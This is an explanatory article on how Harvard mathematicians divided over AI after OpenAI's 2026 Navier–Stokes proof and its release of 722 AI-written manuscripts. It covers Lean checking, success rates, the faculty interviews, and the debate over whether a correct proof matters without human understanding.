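# How Harvard's Mathematicians Divided Over AI After OpenAI's 2026 Results

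## What had OpenAI announced before the Harvard mathematicians were asked?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published mathematical results that its AI systems had found. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), dated September 8, presents a solution to a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years. Four weeks later, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* with several hundred AI-written manuscripts on other questions. On October 21, the Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper, published *Harvard Mathematicians Divided Over AI’s Role in Research and Teaching*. Tang and Zhao (2026) had interviewed a dozen Harvard faculty members, researchers and lecturers in mathematics, who disagreed about how far AI should go in their field.

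### Open problems, proofs and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof, which is a chain of logical steps from axioms and established theorems to the statement in question. Other kinds of evidence do not close a problem. Even if a computer confirms a pattern for the first trillion whole numbers, the problem stays open, because the pattern could fail for a larger number. Mathematicians can close a problem by proving the statement or by disproving it, often with a counterexample, a single case in which the statement fails.

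Mathematicians usually write their proofs in ordinary prose mixed with formulas. They leave out steps that a specialist can fill in and rely on colleagues and journal referees to notice mistakes. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Somebody first has to translate the theorem and its proof into Lean, including the steps that a human author would skip, a process called formalization. People used to do this slowly by hand, but AI systems now do much of it. If Lean accepts the finished text, the theorem, as the text states it, follows from the axioms.

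Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that a person must still check that the statement in Lean is logically equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. If someone formalizing it carelessly wrote "odd" instead of "prime", Lean would accept a valid proof of a trivial statement, and the conjecture would still be open.

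### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. They go back to the nineteenth-century work of Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes, and they apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid treated as a continuous substance, without regard to its individual molecules. For a fluid of constant density they read:

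∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it travels. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

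The Navier–Stokes problem is whether smooth solutions of these equations always exist or can break down. "Smooth" means that the velocity varies across space and time without jumps or kinks. If a fluid starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions, either its motion stays smooth forever or its speed somewhere grows without bound within a finite time. Mathematicians call the second outcome a singularity, or a blow-up. Viscosity works against it, since friction tends to even out differences in speed. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so at a singularity the equations would stop describing the fluid, and one would have to follow its particles instead.

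In 1934 the French mathematician Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalized sense, which left open whether they remain smooth. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for the solution of each. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description. It contains four statements, labelled A to D, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution. Statements A and B assert that smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Statements C and D assert that smooth solutions can fail to exist, and they allow a smooth outside force to act. (A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, B and D a fluid whose motion repeats periodically in space.)

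A breakdown produced with the help of a force proves C, but a fluid with no force applied may still flow smoothly, so the two possible answers are not exact opposites.

### What OpenAI's system proved in September

OpenAI's system proved statements C and D. It showed that a fluid initially at rest, under a smooth force, can develop a singularity in finite time while its total energy stays finite. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches ever longer and thinner, which OpenAI compares to spaghetti. The central region speeds up as it shrinks, at rates that keep the energy bounded.

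The difficulty is keeping the force smooth. One can put almost any incompressible motion into the equations and calculate the force f that would produce it, because f is whatever remains when the other terms are added up. If the velocity becomes infinite, the force normally does too, and it is unsurprising that an infinite force produces an infinite velocity. In OpenAI's vortex, the terms for acceleration, pressure gradient, momentum transfer and viscosity all become very large near the singularity, but they cancel so exactly that the remaining force is still smooth.

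The strategy came from Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years building singularities out of an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution in its own right. By 2023 they had a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations with the viscosity set to zero. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the forces added up to a rough one, so their work did not meet the conditions for the prize. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the two were the heroes of the story.

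Two teams removed the roughness with the help of AI in the same weeks. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. OpenAI's agents proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with no force, which is the "unforced" result in the company's announcement, and then one for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. The Navier–Stokes result, from September, meets the Clay Institute's terms. Neither team announced an answer for Navier–Stokes without a force.

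OpenAI published a Lean formalization together with its written Navier–Stokes proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also checked their Euler proof in Lean, on August 22. Both headline results had therefore been checked by computer before most mathematicians had heard of them. Human readers still had to determine whether the formal statements matched the intended ones and what the arguments meant.

OpenAI had been training a new internal model since August 28, which it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, a model it had already named. It ran many copies of the new model as agents, which can use tools and work on a task over many steps. The agents could run code, read from a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Staff gave some groups the statements that would amount to a proof and other groups the statements that would amount to a disproof.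 After nearly 100 agents reached the Euler result in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached the answer about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize it. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces), and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

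### The order of events

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on September 8. OpenAI's own page bears that date, and Quanta Magazine places the announcement that morning. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), a news story of September 22, reports that OpenAI said the day before that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. Most likely, the news on September 21 was the other problems, and OpenAI mentioned its earlier success alongside them.

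| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 22 | Buckmaster and Alpöge check their proof for the forced Euler equations in Lean | Quanta Magazine |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears rumors that others have solved Millennium Prize Problems and sets its agents to work | OpenAI |
| September 5 | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof; the Lean check ends the next day | OpenAI |
| September 7 | Buckmaster announces the Euler result shortly before midnight | Quanta Magazine |
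| September 8 | OpenAI announces the Navier–Stokes result | OpenAI |
| September 11 | Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, sign a declaration against using famous open problems as tests for AI | The Harvard Crimson |
| September 21 | OpenAI reports more than 100 further results; nine mathematicians announce the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which will advise AI companies on releasing such work | The Harvard Crimson |
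| October 6 | OpenAI publishes the October release | OpenAI |
| October 21 | The Crimson reports on the division among Harvard mathematicians | Tang and Zhao |

OpenAI later learned that the rumors of September 1 were about Buckmaster and Alpöge, but the pair had not solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI credits them with reaching the forced Euler result first and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself.

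### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 preprints, papers that no journal had yet refereed, on the code-hosting site GitHub. OpenAI sorted them into 372 families of related results. They covered number theory, geometry, algebra, topology, mathematical physics and theoretical computer science. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), some of the results bear on three of the five Millennium Prize Problems that were then still open. None of the results solved any of those problems, according to The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026).

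In 1970 mathematicians proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of the released manuscripts, a 62-page paper, addresses the same question for solutions in fractions, which had remained open. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct application for any of the results. Aaronson did not expect engineers to use even the new, very slightly faster method for computing Fourier transforms, a basic operation in signal processing, but did expect practical uses to follow once people had understood the ideas.

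The model worked far more cheaply than it had in September. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of its chatbot that spends the most computing on a question. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that nearly all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that three hours of such thinking uses between 1 and 20 million tokens and costs between $100 and $1,000. Taking the upper end of that token estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof had used at least 6,500 times as many. Some results did not follow the standard procedure, including one about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, and the three-hour average can't be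 used to estimate the computing they took.

How often did the model succeed? OpenAI reported that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers to one problem, the model produced something worth publishing on

372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%

of them. Many of these were partial answers. By the count that Leech and colleagues give, 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions and 100 special cases, and leaves about 37 families with progress of some other kind. The share of attempted problems that the model fully solved was therefore

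234 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 5.9%,

or about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that an earlier OpenAI announcement had reported a rate of 45%, though the two sets of problems need not have been equally hard.

A 6% success rate is extraordinary for problems that specialists had failed to solve, and at a few hundred dollars per result, the low rate hardly matters to whoever pays for the computing. But mathematicians cannot tell from the percentage how likely the model is to solve a given problem. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarizes a report in the technology magazine The Verge, notes that OpenAI did not list every problem it had attempted, so outsiders have little idea what the other 3,600 or so were.

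### How much a computer had checked, and the figure 719

Lean had confirmed only part of the October release when OpenAI published it. According to Signal Desk, OpenAI reported that it had formalized 300 top-line results out of 719 manuscripts, which is 41.7%, usually given as 42%. Because this is a percentage of manuscripts, applying it to the 372 families would give 156 checked results, about half of what OpenAI reported. The figure covered only the formalizations completed by the release, and OpenAI had promised to add more as it obtained them.

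For the remaining manuscripts, readers had to trust the written argument, and some of those arguments failed quickly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 because of a wrong plus or minus sign in one of them. The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. By October 10 another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for research at this level. The three withdrawals were only about 0.4% of the release, but an error in one paper can affect others because many of them rely on one another. The 62-page paper on equations in fractions, for instance, relies on two other new results from the collection.

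These withdrawals also explain the number 719, which appears in accounts of the release. Retraction Watch, which links to the repository's revision history, counts the three withdrawn items as separate manuscripts, leaving 719 of the 722 after October 7. OpenAI did not solve "719 problems", because a single problem may have several manuscripts and some manuscripts contain only partial results. The number of fully solved problems is about 234.

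Tang and Zhao mention neither the October release nor the number 719 in their article, though it came out 15 days after the release. They tie the disagreement at Harvard to the Navier–Stokes result, and the "OpenAI breakthrough" in their full headline refers only to that proof. Their sources may well have been thinking of the October manuscripts when they spoke about AI in research, but the article does not show which of them were.

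### What AI has proved since

The mathematicians also spoke to the Crimson in October before some of the largest results were published. On October 26, OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while the earlier October release had offered a solution only for dimension four. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the second Millennium Prize Problem solved with AI in about three months.

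## Who at Harvard was asked, and how do they use AI in their own research?

William Tang and Lindsey Zhao, contributing writers for the Crimson, interviewed a dozen mathematicians for their October 21 article and named seven of them. Some complained that AI-generated proofs can lack proper citations and thorough explanations, but the reporters do not say how many. They also do not say how they chose the twelve or whether they asked everyone the same questions.

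### What a dozen interviews can show

The interviews establish that certain views exist among Harvard's mathematicians. They are a poor guide to how common each view is. Suppose that one mathematician in ten held some opinion. A random sample of twelve would miss that opinion altogether with a probability of

0.9¹² ≈ 28%,

and a random sample of seven, the number of people the article names, would miss it 48% of the time. Nothing in the article suggests that the sample was random, either. People with strong opinions about AI may have been readier to talk.

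Tang and Zhao identify only two of the seven, Melanie Matchett Wood and Tomer Schlank, as professors. Ahsan Khan and Lorenzo Riva work at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA), and Michał Szachniewicz holds a Benjamin Peirce Fellowship, a fixed-term post for early-career mathematicians. Researchers in such posts have more at stake than a tenured professor, because they will probably have to look for permanent jobs while AI systems produce hundreds of theorems. The reporters quote no doctoral students, who have the most of their careers ahead of them.

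The Crimson article also omits the names of many of the Harvard mathematicians most involved in the subject. CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) lists seven people from Harvard among the 24 who met at the center in September to discuss doctoral training. Of those seven, only Wood appears in the article.

| Speaker | Post at Harvard | Subject of comment |
|---|---|---|
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Professor; member of the Advisory Group | Human understanding |
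| Ahsan Khan | Research associate, CMSA | Whether a result's origin matters |
| Lorenzo Riva | Lecturer, CMSA | Control over published papers |
| Tomer Schlank | Professor | Research use; companies' motives |
| Michał Szachniewicz | Benjamin Peirce Fellow | Routine use; talking to colleagues |
| Brendan Kelly | Director, Introductory Math Program | Technology in first courses |
| Laura DeMarco | Director of undergraduate studies | AI in a collaborative field |

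The seven mostly talked about different things, so they don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of AI. Wood and Khan come closest to disagreeing directly. Wood wants AI to add to human understanding, not replace it, while Khan cares more about whether a result is accurate than about how someone derived it. But Wood supports using AI as a tool, and Khan said nothing against human understanding.

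Schlank uses AI for research but has serious ethical concerns about the companies that sell it. Riva also objects to the companies' behavior and avoids their products. DeMarco, whose department is still working out where AI fits, is optimistic about the community of mathematicians. Kelly spoke about introductory courses, some of which now keep technology out of the classroom. A lecturer could support that policy and still use a chatbot to work on a theorem, so knowing someone's views on teaching would not help much in guessing whether they use AI for research.

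### What they use it for

Schlank told the Crimson that AI had so far been most effective in literature search and coding. A literature search can help a pure mathematician find a result that may already exist in another field under another name, and a short program can test a guess on thousands of examples before anyone tries to prove it. The user can check the output fairly quickly by opening the paper or running the program.

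Szachniewicz uses AI to clean up lecture notes. He prefers discussing mathematical problems with another mathematician to "sitting and typing" with ChatGPT. Riva has avoided AI in his research, largely because he worries that models might plagiarize his work.

Price probably isn't what limits Harvard mathematicians' use of AI. The blog Silicon Reckoner (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, as saying that a Harvard doctoral student told him the university was giving all its PhD students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty free access to Fable, a model made by Anthropic. Buzzard had also told a colleague that any PhD student who was not paying $200 a month for such tools was crazy. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on August 1, mentions free access to the company's best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists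 and mathematicians.

Limited use of this kind was common elsewhere. In July, a reporter for the newsletter Understanding AI spoke with more than 20 mathematicians in Philadelphia, from incoming graduate students to prominent professors. According to the newsletter's article *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a fair number had found AI helpful in limited ways in their research, and many were optimistic about its near-term effect on their own work.

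Lauren Williams, a Harvard professor who does not appear in the Crimson article, has described why a specialist might get less from AI than a beginner does. In the Harvard Gazette's *When you do the math, humans still rule* (February 2026), Williams said that the answers seemed helpful when she asked about subjects she hardly knew, but she noticed mistakes as her questions moved closer to her own expertise. When she asked about her current work, the AI sometimes cited papers under her name that she had never written, and sometimes replaced her question with one that the existing literature could answer. Some of this pattern may arise because Williams could not have spotted the same errors in a field she did not know. She was also describing the models of early 2026, which later ones have far surpassed.

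### Brenner's use of AI to derive a formula

Michael Brenner has gone much further with AI than the people in the Crimson article. He is an applied mathematician with appointments in physics and in Harvard's engineering school. He also holds one of Harvard's first Catalyst Professorships, which are meant to foster work with private companies, in his case Google (Boles, 2026, *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well*). He therefore has a professional interest in Google's models succeeding, but he has also published a detailed account of what one of them did.

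Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026), in *Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery*, used Google's Gemini Deep Think to study cosmic strings, hypothetical thin strands of energy left over from the early universe. A vibrating loop of string would give off gravitational waves at a series of frequencies, numbered N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To find the power at each frequency, one has to integrate a product of two copies of this function over a sphere:

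f(t) = [1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(Nπt)] / (1 − t²)

The denominator is zero at t = 1 and t = −1, which makes the integral awkward to compute. Earlier researchers had found approximations for large N and partial solutions for odd N, but no single exact formula.

The model proposed an intermediate formula together with a short program to evaluate it. A second program compared the result with a high-precision numerical calculation and sent any error back to the model. A search algorithm then chose which approach to pursue next. The system explored about 600 candidates, and the automatic check eliminated more than 80% of them. Once a method had worked, the researchers told the model not to use it again so that it would look for others, and it found six.

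The best of the six writes f(t) as a sum of Gegenbauer polynomials, a standard family of functions. To find each polynomial's coefficient, one multiplies f(t) by 1 − t², which cancels the troublesome denominator. The model came up with the main idea of the derivation, which is to use these polynomials.

At first this method gave an infinite sum. A researcher then gave the results to a larger version of Gemini and asked it to check and simplify them. The larger model corrected an error in another of the six methods, found that the two methods were equivalent, and used this to turn the infinite sum into a finite formula. Brenner and colleagues call the solution autonomous in their summary, but later in the paper describe this last stage as a handoff between a person and the AI.

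The division of labor in this work was very different from the one Schlank describes. Gemini supplied the ideas and the algebra, while people chose the problem, designed the search and decided when to ask for something simpler. The problem suited this arrangement unusually well because a computer could test each proposed formula against a number, which isn't possible for most theorems in pure mathematics.

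Brenner was nevertheless slow to accept OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. He had worked on the problem as a graduate student, and he told Boles that he dropped everything and spent five days on the proof. Afterward he was sure it was progress but "not quite convinced" that it was correct, even though Lean had accepted the formalized version. Brenner argued more broadly that people have to decide when mathematics has advanced, and that machines cannot be "the arbiters of truth".

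### Does the line between routine work and proof still hold?

According to Tang and Zhao, some faculty members accept AI for routine tasks but avoid relying on it for ideas, solutions or proofs. A routine task here is one the mathematician already knows how to do and would do by hand given time. Finding a proof of something new means deciding what to try, often without knowing whether anything will work.

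Much of research falls between proofs and chores. A long proof usually contains lemmas, smaller statements proved on the way to the main one. Speaking on OpenAI's forum in March 2026, Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, described handing AI a lemma that he thought he could prove but did not want to work out on paper. At the time, he had not found AI useful at the deepest level of solving a problem.

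Machines had also begun to contribute ideas before chatbots could prove much. Harvard researchers fed data about elliptic curves, a family of equations important in number theory and cryptography, into machine-learning systems. They found patterns that resemble a swirling flock of birds, as Harvard Gazette's *AI leaps from math dunce to whiz* (2025) recounts. Michael Douglas of the CMSA said that no mathematician had thought to look for them. People then set out to prove what the computer had helped find. In the same article, Melanie Weber, who teaches applied mathematics and computer science at Harvard, already saw AI as a possible sounding board for ideas, a role Szachniewicz prefers to give to colleagues.

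By June, publicly available AI could prove some research-level lemmas. Williams helps run First Proof, a test that gives AI systems unpublished research problems and has mathematicians referee the answers. In trials before the first round in February, AI solved two of ten problems. For the second round, 30 referees met at the CMSA in June to grade four systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that seven of the ten received at least one correct solution. *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* (Moskowitz) quotes Williams as saying that a few solutions were novel, with proofs significantly different from the human ones. Others were wrong, or copied so closely from uncited papers that referees would have rejected them as plagiarism.

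In February, Williams said that AI was not good at making a creative leap. By June she was stressing a different part of the job, telling Johnson that mathematicians have to work out which questions are worth asking, not simply pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. AI had made only a small start on this. Nikhil Srivastava, another organizer of First Proof, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 questions over a few months, one of which was really good.

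The October release then removed most of the remaining doubt about proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples, which sometimes take more searching than insight. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

Some of those arguments impressed mathematicians whose own methods they used. The blog Proofs and Prompts began collecting short reactions from mathematicians two days after the release. In its *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favorite trick, replacing a geometric space with a different kind of object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended their work. OpenAI's model drew on both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considered as far apart as they could be. He called the solutions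 "deeply creative".

This fits part of what Williams said in February, that AI could put known results together. But if Sauer is right about these two solutions, the model also applied known methods in unexpected places, as a good deal of human mathematics does.

The line between routine work and proof is therefore out of date as a claim about what AI can do, but it can still describe how some mathematicians choose to work. Szachniewicz preferred human company, and Riva's objection would stand however good the models became. Schlank's answer does depend on how well the tools perform, but it was limited to one person's research "so far".

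The tools mathematicians had may also have been weaker than the ones OpenAI used. Xiaolei Wu, another contributor to Proofs and Prompts, had tried many times to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F with ChatGPT, and then found the answer in the October release. Wu guessed that OpenAI had used a newer model or more computing. A mathematician with Wu's experience could reasonably have decided in September that AI was not much use for proofs.

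### Hopkins at the MIT panel

By November, mathematicians had moved on to discussing what to make of all these proofs. Michael Hopkins, the George Putnam Professor of Pure and Applied Mathematics at Harvard, spoke on a panel at MIT on November 16 with Jacopo Borga of MIT, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University and Tristan Buckmaster, whose work on the Euler equations had preceded OpenAI's announcement. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026), a report for MIT News, describes the discussion.

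Hopkins gave the harshest verdict on record from a Harvard mathematician: "The papers themselves are nonsense." He also said that AI-generated proofs contain "strange ideas" and that there was still a sense of "AI math versus human math". These last two remarks suggest he meant that the papers make little sense to a human reader. Taken literally, "nonsense" would be false of any paper whose main theorem Lean has verified. It was also hard to find out where the strange ideas came from. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the results.

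Buckmaster said that mathematics must have human understanding to be important. He had used AI to help prove a major theorem three months earlier, so people who insist on understanding don't necessarily avoid AI.

Kra said that mathematics had changed more in two months than in the previous hundred years, and argued that it should no longer matter who proves something first. Hopkins replied that people would still want to be pioneers. Kra answered that they could be pioneers in other ways, for example by explaining how a proof came about.

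### How the Harvard views compare with the first reactions elsewhere

The reactions in Proofs and Prompts sounded more shaken than those in the Crimson article. Tim Santens had thought of one result, a partial step toward the Riemann hypothesis, as "complete science fiction". Wu looked through the group theory section and found almost all the major open problems in the field. Henry Bradford felt disoriented and worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft.

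Much of the difference probably comes from the questions and the timing. The blog's hosts asked for gut feelings within days of the release, when several contributors had just seen problems they cared about solved. Tang and Zhao asked about the use of AI in general and about the Navier–Stokes result, which concerns a single problem in a field that most mathematicians do not work in. The blog's contributors were also self-selected. The hosts published their names without affiliations or career stages, so readers cannot compare junior with senior mathematicians.

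Many of the concerns were the same. Nicholas Williams wrote that the goal must always be human understanding, a point Wood also made to the Crimson. Henry Wilton accused OpenAI of damaging the mathematical community for financial gain, a more forceful version of Schlank's worry about the profit motive. Nicholas Williams was also sad that the era when the ability to solve problems set mathematicians apart seemed to be ending. None of the seven expressed that sadness in the Crimson.

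Sauer wrote that if mathematicians retreat to whatever currently looks like a human strength, their role will keep shrinking. Sauer advised them instead to "radically expand" their view of what a mathematician is and does.

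## Is a correct proof enough if people do not understand it?

Khan's and Wood's remarks to Tang and Zhao suggest different answers, though neither was responding to the other. Khan said general relativity would be the same theory whether its equations came from "Einstein or Hilbert or ChatGPT". Wood, who wants AI to serve human understanding, warned against letting mathematical knowledge "only be stored in machines".

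### The two arguments

Both remarks are too short to be complete arguments. One way to fill in Khan's is this:

1. Who or what found a result has no bearing on whether it is true.
2. What matters about a result is whether it is true.
3. So it does not matter whether a person or an AI system found it.

Wood's could run like this:

1. The point of mathematics is for people to understand it.
2. If nobody can follow a proof, people understand no more than they did before.
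3. So a correct proof from an AI system is not enough until people have understood it.

Wood can accept Khan's first premise and even his conclusion, because a theorem found by a machine meets her standard if people then come to understand it. Khan can agree that understanding is valuable. They disagree only about his second premise, and only if "what matters" means "all that matters". In Tang and Zhao's summary, he makes only the weaker claim that accuracy matters more than derivation.

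Wood's second premise is a little too strong as written here, because just learning that a conjecture is false gives people a reason to stop trying to prove it. Still, Khan's argument implies that a correct proof finishes the work even if nobody understands it, while Wood's implies that nearly all of the work remains.

### Einstein, Hilbert and November 1915

In the summer of 1915 Albert Einstein lectured in Göttingen on his unfinished theory of gravity, and David Hilbert, the leading mathematician there, took up the problem himself. Both were looking for equations that relate the curvature of space and time to the matter and energy in it. Hilbert presented a paper in Göttingen on November 20. Einstein presented his final equations in Berlin five days later. In modern notation they read:

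Rμν − ½ R gμν = (8πG/c⁴) Tμν

The left side describes curvature, and the right side describes matter and energy. G is Newton's gravitational constant, and c is the speed of light.

Many historians supposed from the dates that Hilbert had the equations first. Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel rejected this in *Belated Decision in the Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute* (1997). Their evidence was a set of printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, stamped December 6. In the proofs, Hilbert still imposes extra conditions that favor certain coordinate systems, which general relativity does not do. The equations appear in explicit form only in the version he published in March 1916, which cites Einstein.

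But someone had cut a piece out of the proofs, and in 2004 Friedwardt Winterberg argued that the equations had been on it. Tilman Sauer replied in 2005, arguing from the surrounding text that the missing piece had instead defined R, the curvature quantity from which Hilbert's theory starts. Sauer's reading fits the rest of the document better. Either way, Hilbert had a correct starting point, a single integral from which the equations can be calculated. Physicists still use it and call it the Einstein-Hilbert action.

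This supports Khan's point about origins. Physicists have used the equations for a century without needing to settle who was first. But his phrase "still general relativity" fits the published papers better than it fits what Einstein and Hilbert had in November. Hilbert's theory had extra conditions and assumed that all matter was fundamentally electromagnetic, so the two did not yet have the same theory.

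Einstein's earlier work is more awkward for Khan. In a notebook from 1912 and 1913, Einstein wrote equations very close to the final ones, then gave them up. In *How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (1984), the historian John Norton traced this partly to a mistaken expectation about what the theory should look like when gravity is weak. If a machine had given Einstein the correct equations in 1913, he might well have rejected them.

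### What physicists needed besides the equations

First, they needed predictions. On November 18, a week before he had the final equations, Einstein calculated that Mercury's orbit should turn by an extra 43 arcseconds per century, which matched what astronomers had observed. He could do this early because the term he was still missing is zero in empty space.

They also needed to solve the equations and then understand what the solutions meant. Within weeks, Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution for the space around a spherical mass. His formula seems to break down at a certain radius, and physicists did not agree until about 1960 that this radius marks the horizon of a black hole, where the equations themselves do not break down. Hilbert and Felix Klein could not see how energy was conserved in the theory, so they asked Emmy Noether, who answered in 1918 with a general theorem connecting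 symmetries to conservation laws.

Khan could fairly reply that nobody could have done any of this without the right equations. But people also had to find those equations. At a public discussion in July, recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University traced general relativity back to an apparently useless question about Euclid's axioms. For about 2,000 years, people had wondered whether one of them followed from the other four. Their attempts to find out led to the curved geometry that Einstein needed.

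The example also differs from mathematics because physicists could check Einstein's equations against Mercury's orbit, so they could trust them before they understood them well. Pure mathematicians can't check a theorem by observation. For most of history, someone had to follow the proof to know that a theorem was correct, so people who knew it was correct usually also understood why. Computers now make it possible to know that a theorem is correct without understanding its proof.

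### The four-color theorem

The first large-scale case came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-color theorem. It states that four colors are enough to color any map on a flat surface so that neighboring regions differ. Appel and Haken supposed that some map needed five colors and took the smallest such map. They then listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, at least one of which must occur in it. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a smaller map would also need five colors, which contradicts the choice of the smallest one. The computation took more than a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

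The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had accepted a new kind of evidence for the four-color theorem. No mathematician had surveyed the whole proof, he said, so their acceptance rested partly on something like an experiment. Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that being able to survey a proof helps people check it but is not part of what makes it a proof, and Khan's position depends on an argument like Teller's.

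In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished formalizing the whole argument in Coq, a language similar to Lean. This resolved most of the worry about computer error. But it didn't help people who wanted to know why four colors are enough, because the proof still relied on a long list of cases, though a shorter one than before.

### Thurston on what mathematicians produce

William Thurston, a geometer and Fields Medalist, thought this second complaint was the real one. He wrote *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) in reply to Frank Quinn and Arthur Jaffe, a Harvard mathematical physicist, who had proposed that mathematicians clearly mark speculative work and keep it apart from proved results. Thurston asked how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, because he thought that asking how they prove theorems already assumed too much. In his view, the controversy over Appel and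 Haken arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true, and it had little to do with doubts about whether the two were right.

He was critical of how he had handled his own early work. As a young man he proved one theorem after another about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. His results were correct and admired, but within a few years people were leaving the subject, and advising students to stay away, because they thought he was about to finish it. He had also written for the few experts who already shared his background. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into giving others the ideas they would need to join in.

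The story supports Wood's remark and also goes beyond it. Thurston understood everything he proved about foliations, but the field still suffered because too few other people could use his results. The understanding Wood wants to preserve is shared by a community, so it is not enough for one person to have it.

Thurston's view of reliability has held up less well. He thought mathematics is reliable mainly because people think hard about its ideas, and much less because they check formal arguments. But people can share a mistaken idea for a long time. Quanta Magazine reports that an influential 1996 paper asserted that a certain mathematical object could not exist. Alpöge has since found one with AI, and mathematicians now think the paper was wrong. Mohammed Abouzaid told the magazine that the formal version had made people confident in the result, while the effort to digest the proof had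 "just begun".

At the July discussion, two prominent mathematicians sided with Thurston. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study questioned whether proof was the central activity of mathematics and compared his own work to telling a story. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, said that mathematicians had always valued human understanding and had used other things as stand-ins for it. One can hold this view of understanding, which Wood shares, along with Khan's view of origins. When an interviewer asked Venkatesh whether he minded if a proof came from a machine, he saw no reason why a machine could not produce something he found interesting.

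### The AI proof that Wood helped rewrite

Wood has done the kind of work she recommends. In May she and eight other mathematicians rewrote an OpenAI model's proof and added their reflections on it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) describes their version as "human-digested" and somewhat simpler and more general than the original.

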